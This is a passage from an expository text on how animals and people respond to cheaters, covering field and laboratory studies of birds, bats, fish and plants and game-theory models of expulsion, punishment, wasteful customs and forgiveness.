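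Ostracism adds less when the farmer meets all the neighbours equally often. A farmer who expects exclusion for a single offence may as well cheat everybody in the same season. With five neighbours, the farmer gains 5 by cheating them all and loses 10 in each later season, so cooperation still requires a δ of at least 1/3, the same as with one neighbour.

The two responses also differ when several people work on a shared project. Suppose five farmers maintain an irrigation ditch and one stops digging. If a second farmer stops in protest, the other three also get less water, whereas closing the first farmer's sluice harms only the first farmer.

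### Partner control and partner choice

Biologists often divide responses to cheating into partner control and partner choice. Carter (2015), in *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, describes partner control as giving a partner more or less depending on what that partner gives back. Partner choice means deciding whom to deal with at all. Refusal and punishment are therefore forms of control, and switching is a form of choice. Ostracism is partner choice by a whole group against the same individual. Many researchers use "reciprocity" only for partner control, but Carter points out that Trivers also included partner choice, since someone can replace a subtle cheater with a new friend.

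Partner control can make a cheater behave better if the cheater can adjust and has something to lose from this partner. Partner choice can protect the victim even if the cheater never changes, but it can also hurt a partner who has done nothing wrong. In an experiment by Fruteau and colleagues (2009), which Carter recounts, one low-ranking wild vervet monkey could open a food container for her whole group. The others immediately began to groom her more, relative to the grooming she gave. When the researchers gave a second low-ranking female the same ability, the first one's advantage fell by roughly half. She had not cheated anyone, but she now had a competitor. A drop in help therefore does not by itself show that animals are responding to cheating.

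### Refusal among flycatchers and rats

Pied flycatchers are small songbirds that drive owls away from their nests by diving at them and shrieking, and neighbouring pairs sometimes join in. Krams and colleagues (2008) used this behaviour to test whether pairs refuse to help neighbours that have not helped them. They set up 44 groups of three nest boxes, spaced about 50 metres apart within each group. They put a model owl near the first pair's box while holding the second pair captive, so that only the third pair could help. About an hour later, they put owls near the second and third pairs' boxes at the same time. *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (Stevens and Duque, 2016) reports that, of 32 first pairs, 30 attacked the owl near the pair that had helped them, two stayed at their own nest, and none went to the pair that had not helped.

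In a follow-up that Carter describes, the researchers put an owl near only the second pair's box. The third pair came to help in 8 of 9 trials, but the first pair did not. The third pair had been present at the mobbing that the second pair missed, but had not gone without help. The victim seems to have refused to help the offender, but there is no sign that the neighbourhood as a whole excluded it.

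The birds had to remember for about an hour which neighbours had come. They may not have had to recognise individual birds, because they could have identified neighbours by the fixed locations of their nest boxes. Stevens and Duque make the same point about cleaner fish, whose clients can return to a place without recognising the cleaner there.

Critics have asked whether a bird sacrifices anything by joining a mob. *Game theory in biology* argues that birds joining a mob face less risk than the parents who start it, and benefit if a large mob drives the owl out of the area. It adds that joiners often belong to other species, which would make reciprocity surprisingly demanding for them. Krama and colleagues (2012) examined whether helping involves a sacrifice by varying the distance between boxes. When the boxes were 20 to 24 metres apart, flycatchers helped their neighbours whether or not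 those neighbours had helped them, but at 69 to 84 metres they helped only those that had. Carter's explanation is that a nearby owl threatens the helper's own nest, so attacking it benefits the helper in any case, whereas attacking a more distant owl is worthwhile mainly for the help it brings later.

Krams and colleagues (2013) then tested whether the birds excuse a neighbour that could not have come to help. In some trials they removed the second pair and played its alarm calls, so that it seemed present but unwilling. The first pair later helped it in only 2 of 20 cases, compared with 20 of 21 when the second pair had been entirely absent. In the original 2008 experiment, the captive pair could not come either, yet its neighbours still refused to help it. The two results conflict unless the birds in 2008 had some sign that the captives were nearby.

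Experiments with laboratory rats are easier to interpret, because the experimenter controls what each animal receives. Usually, one rat pulls a platform that brings food to another, and the two later swap places. *In search of prosociality in rodents* counts 18 rodent studies that used pulling or lever-pressing tasks of this kind, and in 17 of them the animals tended to give more to partners that had been generous. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, report that the effect survives delays of up to six days and that rats respond to their last encounter with a partner, much as tit-for-tat does. Rats are also more likely to give oat flakes to a partner that gave them banana than to one that gave them carrot, which they like less. It is unclear how much this matters for rats in the wild.

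Experiments with blue jays show the role of the discount factor. Pairs of jays did not learn to cooperate when the rewards matched a prisoner's dilemma. But Stevens and Duque report that in a 2002 experiment, which Stevens co-authored, jays cooperated reliably with a reciprocating partner once the experimenters had made the jays more patient.

### Food sharing in vampire bats

Common vampire bats feed only on blood and die after about 70 hours without it. A bat that has fed will often regurgitate part of its meal for one that has not. Wilkinson, in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984), found that sharing in the wild depended equally on how closely two bats were related and on their opportunity to reciprocate. Most of this sharing was maternal care. According to Carter, 77 of the 110 donations that Wilkinson observed went to the donor's offspring. Wilkinson also tested unrelated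 bats in captivity, and they fed a past donor on 4 of 6 possible occasions, which is more often than chance would predict but a very small sample.

Carter and Wilkinson (2013) repeated the test on a larger scale. They kept related and unrelated bats together for more than two years, so that all were equally familiar, and then removed one bat at a time, fasted it for a day and returned it to the group. Other bats fed it in 48 of 52 trials. How much one bat gave another depended mainly on how much it had received from that bat, which was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. About 64 per cent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if the bats had ignored kinship.

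This pattern fits reciprocity but does not show that bats refuse cheaters, because two bats that like each other's company would also feed each other. Carter therefore tried to provoke a refusal. He matched each of 14 females with a bat that had fed her before, usually her mother or adult daughter. Three times over three weeks, he kept both bats hungry at once so that neither could feed the other. In the first of these trials, the females were fed for almost four minutes less than in the trial before, and other bats did not make up the difference. When the pairs could share again, they did so about as much as before. Sharing fell by an average of 21 seconds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 177 seconds to a rise of 136.

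The result counts against strict tit-for-tat between close companions, but it's weak evidence against reciprocity in general. The interval is wide, and 8 of the 11 bats in the comparison were paired with a mother or daughter, whom they had reason to feed anyway. The bats could also have kept up their relationships by grooming, which Carter did not measure during those weeks. A more basic problem is that none of the partners had cheated. Like the farmer with the broken leg, they had been unable to give, and a bat that could distinguish inability from refusal would have had no reason to stop feeding them.

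There is better evidence that bats build up trust gradually. For *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020), Carter, Farine and colleagues brought together females from two distant sites in Panama and ran 638 fasting trials over 15 months. New grooming relationships formed in about 52 per cent of possible pairs, but new food-sharing relationships in only 11 per cent. Before a bat first fed a new partner, that partner groomed it at an increasing rate, which stopped rising once feeding began. Starting with grooming limits the possible loss, as exchanging in instalments does. The very first contacts seem to matter less. Researchers later scored the first six hours of 35 of these introductions and reported the result in their title, *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions*.

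The bats' choice of partners also depended on who else was available. Strangers housed in pairs or small groups first shared food after 18 days on average, compared with 232 days in a large group that included familiar bats. Having many partners also seems to be useful. In Carter's earlier experiment, females that had fed more bats in previous years had more donors when they went hungry, and the number of donors accounted for about half of the variation in how much food they received.

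Food sharing in vampire bats therefore shows partner choice more clearly than refusal. It does require bats to remember individuals, since bats that roost together treat one another differently over months and years. Schweinfurth and Call suggest that bats need not keep a tally of food given and received. A bat could come to like those that have fed it, and help the ones it likes.

### Doubts about reciprocity in animals

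Some biologists think the bats' behaviour can be explained without reciprocity. Hammerstein (2003) suggested that the captive bats fed non-relatives by mistake, because they had no relatives nearby with which to compare them. Clutton-Brock (2009) proposed that hungry bats pester others into feeding them. In Carter and Wilkinson's experiment, however, the bats lived with relatives and still fed non-relatives. Donors, rather than the hungry bats, started 62 per cent of the feeding bouts outside mother–offspring pairs, and larger or older bats, which might have been better at pestering, received no more food than others.

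Clutton-Brock's suggestion resembles an older argument about chimpanzees. Moore (1984), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Sharing*, distinguishes helping, which always leaves the helper worse off at the time, from sharing, which may not. A chimpanzee with a carcass attracts others that beg for meat and might attack. If guarding the whole carcass would leave the owner worse off than losing a fifth of it, the owner does better to give that fifth away and eat the rest undisturbed. The owner may also gain status, because begging is submissive behaviour. Nobody has to return anything later. In support, Moore notes that dominant males receive meat more often than lower-ranking ones, as they would if owners shared to avoid being attacked.

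The argument applies best to food that another animal could seize. It applies less well to a regurgitated meal, which a hungry bat cannot take by force, and hardly at all to a rescue, because, as Moore says, threats from a drowning person may not be very effective. Still, it is a reason not to treat every gift of food as a favour that someone must repay.

Clutton-Brock objects more broadly that no supposed case of animal reciprocity has shown a net loss to the helper at the time of helping. Carter replies that this standard is nearly impossible to meet if it refers to lifetime reproduction, because reciprocity prevents such a loss. The objection still has some force, because a helper that benefits immediately from helping has no temptation to cheat, as with the flycatchers whose nests were close together. But a researcher can look for a short-term disadvantage, such as giving away food or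 facing a greater risk of attack, without measuring lifetime reproduction.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Game theory in biology* reserves "reciprocity" for exchanges in which cheating would bring an immediate gain and each partner controls the other by withholding help. It distinguishes this from pseudo-reciprocity, in which an animal invests in a partner because the partner's self-interested behaviour will benefit the investor. The review finds that even Trivers's non-human examples do not meet its definition of reciprocity. Carter, and Schweinfurth and Call, use the word for any help that depends on help received, and they find such help in many species.

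A more important question about how animals respond to cheaters is whether they give less after receiving less. Rats do so in the laboratory, and experiments suggest that flycatchers do too. Carter and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had unambiguously demonstrated this in animals with long-term bonds. Carter thinks this lack of evidence is to be expected, because close partners exchange several kinds of help over long periods and tolerate short-term imbalances.

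A 20-year study of birds supports his point about time. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) tracks superb starlings in Kenya through 40 breeding seasons. In each group, some birds breed and others help to feed and defend the young, and many switch roles during their lives. The researchers saw help returned in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have seen it. The average gap between giving help and receiving it was 272 days. Helping rates were 169 per cent higher in pairs that reciprocated, after allowing for kinship.

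Starlings survive and breed better in larger groups, so a bird might help any breeder to enlarge its group. Earl and colleagues found that helpers preferred particular unrelated breeders, a preference that enlarging the group does not explain. But the study was observational, and nobody prevented a starling from returning help to see whether its partner would stop helping. The birds may therefore keep up these relationships without ever refusing to help a cheater.

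### Cleaner fish that lose a client or get chased

On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, which biologists call clients. Cleaners prefer the client's mucus, and a cleaner that bites off mucus is cheating. *Game theory in biology* reports that clients respond by leaving or by chasing the cleaner. Leaving is partner switching if another cleaner is within reach, and chasing is punishment.

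Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested both responses in a laboratory experiment published in 2005. They offered cleaners plates carrying two foods, one of which the fish preferred. Whenever a cleaner took the preferred food, the experimenters either pulled the plate away or chased the fish with it. Under both treatments, cleaners learned to eat more of the food they liked less. Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, cite this and earlier work by the same pair as evidence that punishment makes a cleaner more cooperative towards the same client later. The client that chases a cleaner can therefore make up for the effort through better service.

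A client needs no memory to chase a cleaner that has just bitten it, but to avoid that cleaner later, it needs to remember at least where the bite happened. The cleaner has to learn from the encounter, and Carter cites evidence that cleaners remember when and where they met a client and what happened.

Other fish can respond too. According to Carter's summary of this research, clients avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, and cleaners behave better when visiting clients are watching. Cleaners also punish other cleaners for cheating. If many clients avoid the same cleaner, the effect is similar to ostracism, although each client acts on what it has seen rather than on a group decision.

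Some cichlid fish offer a closer parallel to expulsion from a group. Subordinates help raise other fish's young in exchange for being allowed to stay. Carter cites work by Zöttl and colleagues (2013) showing that related subordinates help less, apparently because the group tolerates them more readily. The same tolerance could weaken exclusion in any group of relatives, since members would be reluctant to expel their own kin.

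### Plants that cut off support

Soybeans supply sugars to rhizobia, bacteria that live in nodules on the plant's roots and convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. A strain that took the sugars without fixing nitrogen would save energy, and the plant cannot recognise or remember strains. Kiers and colleagues (2003) turned normally cooperative rhizobia into cheaters by surrounding their nodules with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to fix. These bacteria reproduced about half as much as those in ordinary air, and the plants appeared to be reducing the nodules' oxygen supply. Later work that Carter cites found that the strength of the response matched how much nitrogen the bacteria provided, so it also acts against subtle cheating.

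Biologists call such a response a sanction. In the terms used here, it is refusal, because the plant withholds a benefit. Punishment requires some sacrifice from the punisher, whereas a soybean saves resources when it stops supplying a useless nodule. The refusal can look like punishment because the bacteria are confined to their nodule and cannot find another host in the meantime.

Fig trees let researchers compare sanctions across species. A female fig wasp enters a fig, lays eggs in some of its flowers, and dies there. In most of the species that Jandér and Herre studied, she also pollinates the flowers with pollen she collected in the fig where she was born. This active pollination takes time and energy. In other species, pollination is passive, and pollen sticks to the wasp as she leaves her birthplace, so she has little to gain by avoiding it.

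Jandér and Herre studied four actively and two passively pollinated fig species in Panama. They produced wasps without pollen by removing the male flowers from ripe figs before the female wasps emerged. They put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig and counted the offspring. In the passively pollinated species, pollen made no difference. In the actively pollinated species, trees aborted more of the figs without pollen, which killed all the larvae inside, and fewer wasps developed in those that remained.

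The loss varied widely between species. In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs matured at 2.8 per cent of the rate of pollinated figs, and those that matured produced 4.9 per cent as many wasps. A wasp without pollen therefore had about 0.14 per cent of the reproductive success of one with pollen. In *Ficus popenoei*, its relative success was 67 per cent.

Jandér and Herre also examined wild wasps. About 5 per cent of those arriving at *F. popenoei*, which had the weakest sanctions, carried no pollen, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the other actively pollinated species. They found no pollen-free wasps among 2,151 passive pollinators. Across the four actively pollinated species, the correlation between the strength of sanctions and the share of wasps without pollen was −0.996. Four species are too few to show that weak sanctions cause cheating, but the correlation is in the direction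 the theory predicts.

These sanctions do not need repeated encounters, because the wasp dies in the fig and the sanction falls on her offspring. The tree does not need to recognise her, but it does need to connect the missing pollen with the wasp responsible, which becomes harder when several wasps enter the same fig. If the tree responds to the fig as a whole, a wasp without pollen can benefit from the pollen that others bring. In *F. citrifolia*, 52 per cent of wasps were alone in their fig, compared with 7 per cent in *F. popenoei*. If a wasp without pollen escaped the sanction whenever she shared a fig, her expected loss of offspring would be about 52 per cent in *F. citrifolia* and only 2.3 per cent in *F. popenoei*. If arriving without pollen let her produce 3 per cent more offspring, she would gain from cheating in *F. popenoei* but not in *F. citrifolia*.

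No one knows whether wasps gain anything by leaving pollen behind. Jandér and Herre suggest that the wasps could save time and carry less weight, but they did not measure a benefit or establish that daughters inherit the trait. They call the wasps cheaters because the wasps lay eggs without pollinating. *Cheaters must prosper*, the review by Jones and colleagues that found few proven cheaters in the wild, would require evidence that the wasps benefit. The soybean experiment does not provide such evidence either, because its bacteria had no choice but to give nothing. It shows how a plant responds to such a partner, and that response would hold back cheaters if they arose. Effective sanctions would also make proven cheaters rare, so their rarity cannot settle whether cheating is a serious threat to these partnerships.

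Megan Frederickson, who also co-wrote that review, has questioned whether sanctions evolved in response to cheaters at all. Plants commonly abort unpollinated flowers and move resources to the parts that yield most. Jandér and Herre agree that fig sanctions are probably a modified form of this process, and that trees use them to direct resources to the figs that benefit them most. A tree that drops an unpollinated fig therefore benefits straight away, whether or not this makes any wasp more likely to carry pollen.

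## When a threat to expel is credible

People who expel a cheater usually lose something by it, unlike a fig tree that drops an unpollinated fig. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, illustrate this with a parable about a tribe whose hunters each get more meat when more people hunt. By custom, anyone who stays behind to fish still shares the meat. The elders decide that the tribe must drive out anyone who avoids the hunt. The next day a strong man called Uurguu stays behind. The others expel him at once, even though he points out that he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow and that they will eat better if they keep him.

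Uurguu is right that expelling him can't undo his absence from the hunt and only makes future hunts smaller. But if the others spare him for this reason, nobody needs to fear expulsion. Expelling a cheater is also difficult even when everyone wants him gone, because each member would rather have somebody else confront him.

### Leaving enforcement to others

Suppose a cheater will leave if any one of three members confronts him. Confronting him costs 1, and his departure is worth 4 to each member. Each member would confront him if sure that neither of the others would, but would rather wait if sure that another member would do it. In the equilibrium where all three act with the same probability, the chance that any member's two companions both hold back is 1/4. Each member therefore holds back half the time, and nobody acts one time in eight.

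Agreeing in advance on who should act would solve this. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), groups reached such an understanding without discussing it. They left punishment to their strongest member, even when that person lost money by punishing.

A second-order free-rider cooperates but leaves the burden of excluding or punishing cheaters to others. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) explains how such people can undermine punishment. They enjoy the same cooperation as the punishers with less of the burden, so they become more common, until too few punishers remain to deter cheating. The group could also punish members who fail to punish, but then someone has to take on the burden of enforcing that rule.

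In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modeled "moralists", who cooperate, punish those who do not, and punish those who fail to punish. They showed that a population of moralists is evolutionarily stable if punishment hurts enough.

The same argument works for useless conduct, which is why the words "or anything else" in the title matter. Suppose ten people must each perform a pointless daily ritual that lowers their own payoff by 1, and each of the other nine takes 0.5 from anyone who skips it. Skipping the ritual saves 1 and loses 4.5. If punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.2, a member who declines to punish an offender saves 0.2 and also loses 4.5. Each member does best by performing and enforcing the ritual, although all ten would be better off without it.

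Henrich and Boyd accept the logic but doubt that people really punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. They propose that people copy both the majority and whoever is most successful. Once nearly everyone cooperates, people need to punish only occasional mistakes, so a second-order free-rider gains very little by not punishing, and a weak tendency to conform can outweigh that gain. If people make mistakes one time in a hundred, and punishment reduces the offender's payoff by four times as much as the punisher's, their formula requires a weight of only about 0.25 per cent on copying the majority. Without punishment, conformity could sustain cooperation only if its weight exceeded 50 per cent.

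Conformity can keep punishment common, but it works against punishment while punishers are rare. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, suggest that punishers could still become established by acting together. A lone punisher who attacks every free-rider soon loses too much. In their model, members signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. Punishing together also reduces each member's losses.

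*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (2012) gives some support to Henrich and Boyd's doubts. When participants punished one another individually, allowing them to punish non-punishers too made no significant difference to cooperation. When they could instead pay into a punishment fund before the game, allowing punishment of non-punishers led more people to choose the fund and fewer to cheat, though the group's overall earnings fell.

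A punishment fund makes it easier to identify second-order free-riders, the members who don't contribute to punishing cheaters, because anyone can see who has not paid. When members punish individually, nobody can tell who would refuse to punish until somebody cheats. In the simulations in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), punishment funds survive only if they also penalise those who do not contribute.

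### How a last round can support cooperation

A known last round destroys cooperation in the favour game, but Hirshleifer and Rasmusen use one to make expulsion credible in their model. Each round begins with a vote, and a single member's vote is enough to expel any other. Those who remain choose whether to cooperate and then share the output equally. An expelled member misses one round and can then return.

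In an example group of three, cooperating costs a member 20 and being expelled costs 25. Output per member is 30 if all three cooperate and 18 if only two do. Two cooperators therefore produce 54 in total, and if they would produce as much without the third person, expelling that person raises their shares to 27 each. The table shows what each person has left after costs.

| | Each cooperator | The third member |
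|---|---|---|
| **All three cooperate** | 10 | 10 |
| **The third member cheats and stays** | −2 | 18 |
| **The third member is out for the round** | 7 | −25 |

If all three cheat, each gets 0. A single cheater gains 8 for the round. If the other two expel a cheater who would otherwise go back to cooperating, they each lose 3.

In the last round everybody cheats, as in the favour game. Each member gets 0 whether the group has two members or three, so the others lose nothing by expelling someone at the start of that round. The outcast gets −25 instead of 0. A member who cheats in the next-to-last round therefore gains 8 but loses 25 in the last round, so members cooperate if 25δ ≥ 8, or δ ≥ 0.32. In earlier rounds an outcast also misses a round of cooperation worth 10, so the condition becomes 35δ ≥ 8, or δ ≥ 0.23.

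In earlier rounds, expelling a member lowers each remaining member's payoff by 3. Under Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's strategy, Banishment, a member cooperates until the last round and votes against anyone who broke the strategy's rules in the round before. Cheating breaks the rules, and so does voting against an innocent member or failing to vote against a guilty one.

Suppose Uurguu has cheated and one of the other two members doesn't vote to expel Uurguu. The third member's vote expels Uurguu anyway, and the member who withheld a vote faces expulsion in the next round. That member can gain by cheating before then, but when δ is close to 1, the gain is too small to make up for being expelled. Banishment is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

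The two members could still gain by departing from Banishment together. If they agree to let Uurguu stay and he returns to work, each gains 3. Subgame perfection does not rule out such agreements, because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The group could avoid this temptation by waiting to expel him until the last round, when they lose nothing by doing so. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen consider this simpler strategy but find that it works under narrower conditions, since an offender who expects expulsion at the end can cheat in every round until then. In the example, even with no discounting, a loss of 25 outweighs the gain from three rounds of cheating at 8 each, but not from four.

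When no one knows which round will be the last, a version of Banishment can still support cooperation if δ is at least 0.23, the threshold for the early rounds. If the group could respond to cheating only by ending cooperation forever, a member would compare 18 now with 10 in every round, and δ would have to be at least 0.44. Expulsion therefore lets less patient people cooperate.

### What could make the threat fail

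The last-round argument depends on a tie, because a member gets 0 whether or not they expel someone. If voting takes even a little effort, nobody votes. The threat then disappears from the last round, and cooperation unravels back to the first. The same happens if members enjoy each other's company even when nobody cooperates, because they would lose some of that enjoyment by expelling a friend in the last round. Imprisonment has a similar problem when taxpayers have to pay for it.

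If members gain from an expulsion, for example by seizing the outcast's property, they have a reason to expel someone who has done nothing wrong. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen exclude cartels from their model because competing sellers usually gain when one of them has to leave the market.

To break the tie, they add what they call a little morality, a small satisfaction in expelling someone who has broken the rules. If it exceeds the cost of voting, members strictly prefer to vote in the last round. Banishment then also becomes the only equilibrium, whereas without morality there is another in which members cheat throughout and expel nobody. Cooperating without any threat would require a much stronger conscience. In the example, guilt would have to outweigh a gain of 8 in every round, while a satisfaction of 0.1 is enough for members to carry out an expulsion that costs 0.05. Kindness would not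 help in the same way, because people who care about the outcast's welfare may be reluctant to vote.

Henrich and Boyd object that any real punishment leaves the punisher worse off, and they name this model among those that assume otherwise. The objection is strongest when there is a known last round and no morality. In the endless version, a small loss to the punishers doesn't make the threat less credible, because a member who avoids the loss by not voting faces expulsion in the next round. But that version relies on the endless series of threats that Henrich and Boyd also find unrealistic. People may need only the simple rule that protecting a cheater is itself an offence, though whether they follow it is an empirical question.

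Expulsion is also easier when the cheater has no intention of reforming. If Uurguu will never hunt, each of the others gets −2 if they keep him and 7 if they expel him. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) analyses a model of this kind, in which cooperators can accept a lower payoff to exclude free-riders from a shared benefit. Exclusion can spread even when it sometimes fails, and the players need not meet again or know each other's reputations. It can also withstand second-order free-riders, the cooperators who leave excluding to others. An excluder's group always has at least one excluder in it, while a second-order free-rider will sometimes be in a group with none and have to share with the free-riders. Exclusion therefore withstands second-order free-riders only if at least a few free-riders remain in the population.

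Even when people leave by choice, the effect on those who remain matters. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) gives the example of a patient who switches to private health care, making public hospitals less crowded. In its model, whether the freedom to opt out helps punishment evolve depends on whether those who leave help or harm the public good.

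### Wasteful customs

The threat of expulsion can also support customs that make everyone worse off. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six players, two rounds and no discounting. In each round, a player can follow a custom or do something more useful. If all six follow the custom, each gets 25, and if all six ignore it, each gets 100. If only some ignore it, those players get 40 each and the followers get 0. Without expulsion, ignoring the custom is always better for the individual, so everyone ignores it in both rounds and earns 200 in total.

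Now suppose the group can expel anyone who broke the custom in the first round, and an outcast gets −150 in the second. A lone rebel earns 40 in the first round and loses 150 in the second, for a total of −110. Someone who conforms in the first round earns 25, then 100 in the second, when everybody drops the custom, for a total of 125. The others are willing to expel a rebel because each of them will get 100 in the last round however many are left. Everyone therefore conforms in the first round, although each would have earned 75 more if the whole group had ignored the custom from the start.

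One example is traders who refuse to hire Black workers because others would stop dealing with them if they did. In the model, such a custom could last without benefiting anyone, but it need not last, since ignoring it and expelling nobody is also an equilibrium. A little morality could make matters worse, because if people enjoy expelling anyone who breaks a custom, whatever the custom is, they have a positive reason to enforce a bad one.

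Laboratory groups also enforce harmful conduct. In a standard public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common fund. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which each contribution reduced both the contributor's earnings and the group's total. When players could punish one another, they contributed more and their groups ended up poorer. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was available. They may have been applying a rule from other settings, where contributing usually helps. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people will enforce a harmful norm than that such a norm would survive once everyone understood its effects.

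Rewards can have a similar effect. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that wasteful contributions increased when participants could reward each other.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

Banishment requires every member to know who cheated and who failed to vote. In many communities only the two people involved know what happened, and the rest depend on the victim to tell them. Ali and Miller (2016) ask in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* whether the victim would want to report the cheating.

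Their simplest example has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, each of whom deals with the other two. Pairs meet at random times, and nobody outside a pair sees when the two meet or what they do. At each meeting, both people choose how much effort to make. Effort *a* lowers a person's own payoff by *a*² and raises the partner's by *a* + *a*², so if both choose *a*, each gains *a*. Someone who makes no effort while the partner chooses *a* gains *a* + *a*². Before choosing, they can tell each other about earlier meetings, and they can leave things out but cannot make things up.

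Suppose each pair meets once per unit of time on average and the discount rate is 0.1, so that a payoff one unit later is worth roughly a tenth less. Future cooperation with one partner is then worth 10a today. If each pair keeps its dealings separate, Ann will cooperate with Bob as long as

a + a² ≤ a + 10a,

so they can sustain an effort of at most 10. If something forced everybody to report everything, cheating Bob would cost Ann her future with Carol too. The last term would become 20a, and effort could reach 20.

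If Bob has to tell Carol himself that Ann cheated him, Ann may meet Carol first and cheat her as well. This possibility lowers the effort that the threat can support to about 13.2, which is still better than 10. But this figure assumes that Bob will tell Carol the truth.

Suppose the usual effort is 13.2 and Ann has just cheated Bob. If Bob tells Carol, both will shun Ann for ever. As an isolated pair, Bob and Carol can then sustain an effort of only 10, which is worth 110 to Bob (10 today and 100 in the future). If he says nothing, Carol puts in 13.2 as usual, and he can cheat her for 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188. He therefore does better by hiding what Ann did and cheating Carol. He will report honestly only if the usual effort, a, is low enough that a + a² is no more than 110, which means an effort of 10 or less. Separate pairs could sustain that much without the threat of ostracism.

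Bob's problem is that he has less to lose once Ann has gone, though he is willing to punish her and has no reason to fear her revenge. Cheating Carol would have ended his dealings with both women before, but now it would end only his dealings with Carol, who does not know that he has less to lose.

Ali and Miller prove that the same limit applies in larger groups. Suppose everyone except Carol has cheated Bob since he and Carol last met. If Bob reports this honestly, he and Carol will have nobody else to deal with, so their effort can be at most 10. If he says nothing, Carol cannot tell that he has been cheated, so he could exploit any effort above 10 that she would make if he had not been. Permanent ostracism, under which innocent people always report everything and shun the guilty for ever, can therefore do no better than separate pairs.

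This result seems more troubling for small groups than for large ones. In a group of three, the difficulty arises after a single act of cheating, which is what the threat has to deter. In a group of fifty, it arises only after forty-eight people have cheated the same victim. A community might accept that such a victim would lie and still expect honest reports when only one person has cheated. Ali and Miller's definition of permanent ostracism excludes such a rule, so the theorem does not show that it would fail.

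### How forgiveness restores honest reports

If the group will eventually readmit Ann, Bob has more to lose by cheating Carol. If he tells Carol the truth and keeps cooperating, he can resume dealing with Ann when she returns. If he cheats Carol, the others will shun him too, and he may still be an outcast when Ann comes back.

In Ali and Miller's version, each guilty person's exclusion ends at a random time. They prove that this supports more cooperation than permanent ostracism if the discount rate is below 2λ(n − 3), where λ is the rate at which each pair meets and n is the number of people. The condition requires at least four people. With four people and one meeting per pair per unit of time, any discount rate below 2 satisfies it.

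The improvement can be small. Formulas in Ali and Miller's *Ostracism and Forgiveness Online Appendix* (2016) imply that, at a discount rate of 0.1, four people do best if an exclusion lasts about 65 units of time on average. They can then sustain an effort of about 10.6, compared with 10 in separate pairs and 30 if something forced everyone to report. Forgiving sooner would make Ann less afraid to cheat.

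The timing of forgiveness must also differ from person to person. If the group forgave everybody at the same moment, Bob's exclusion for cheating Carol would end when Ann's did. He would miss none of Ann's time back in the group, so her return would give him no reason to stay honest. Ali and Miller show that simultaneous forgiveness is no better than separate pairs. With exclusions that last 20 units of time on average, it could support an effort of at most about 6.7.

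With three people, a different arrangement is possible, in which a guilty person has to earn readmission by working once while an innocent partner does nothing. This work is demanding enough to cancel the whole value of being readmitted, so cheaters cannot profit from forgiveness. Victims gain from reporting because they may receive the benefit of the work. In the running example, ordinary effort reaches 13.2, the highest level at which Ann would cooperate if Bob could be relied on to tell the truth. Earning readmission requires an effort of about 16.7, which costs her about 278. Extending the arrangement to four or more people is difficult because they may not all know who is guilty or what the others know.

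Case studies of villages and trading communities often describe offenders who return to good standing, which would be puzzling if permanent exclusion worked best. Ali and Miller's model offers one explanation. A community may also forgive because the offence could have been a mistake, or because, like Uurguu's tribe, it would benefit from having the offender back.

### Anger, rewards and proof

An angry victim might report a cheater regardless of the consequences. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, a little morality is enough because the voter is indifferent between the two choices, but Bob is far from indifferent. At an effort of 13.2, he gains 78 more by keeping quiet and cheating Carol than by telling her, which is about what he would get from six meetings of ordinary cooperation. His anger at Ann or his reluctance to cheat Carol would have to be at least strong enough to offset that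 gain. If the group aimed for an effort only slightly above 10, much weaker feelings would be enough.

Carol could also reward Bob for reporting, for example with a payment. Ali and Miller find that rewards can help in the favour game and similar symmetric exchanges, but cannot give Bob more from his dealings with Carol than the best he could get if the two formed a separate pair. A larger reward would not be credible, because Carol would rather keep the reward and end the relationship.

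The order in which people report also matters. If Bob and Carol report at the same time, Bob may tell the truth because he thinks Carol already knows that Ann is guilty. But this requires him to infer, only from being cheated himself, that Ann has probably cheated Carol as well. When Ali and Miller exclude strained beliefs like this, and require innocent partners to cooperate at least as much as a separate pair would, permanent ostracism again does no better than separate pairs.

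The assumption that Bob can hide facts but not invent them favours ostracism. If he could also lie, he would have more ways to mislead Carol, so the negative result would still hold. Forgiveness would become harder to arrange, because only the first victim spreads the news in Ali and Miller's construction, and Ann could invent an earlier victim to keep Bob from reporting her.

Permanent ostracism works if everyone knows when each pair met and the partners can prove what happened. Carol would then notice if Bob said nothing about a meeting with Ann, and could treat his silence as a sign that something had gone wrong. Two people could make their meeting public by signing and dating a document beforehand and filing it where others can see it. But if people can prove only the date, Ann and Bob can both say that the meeting went well, and each has a reason to do so.

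## Expulsion and shunning in human groups

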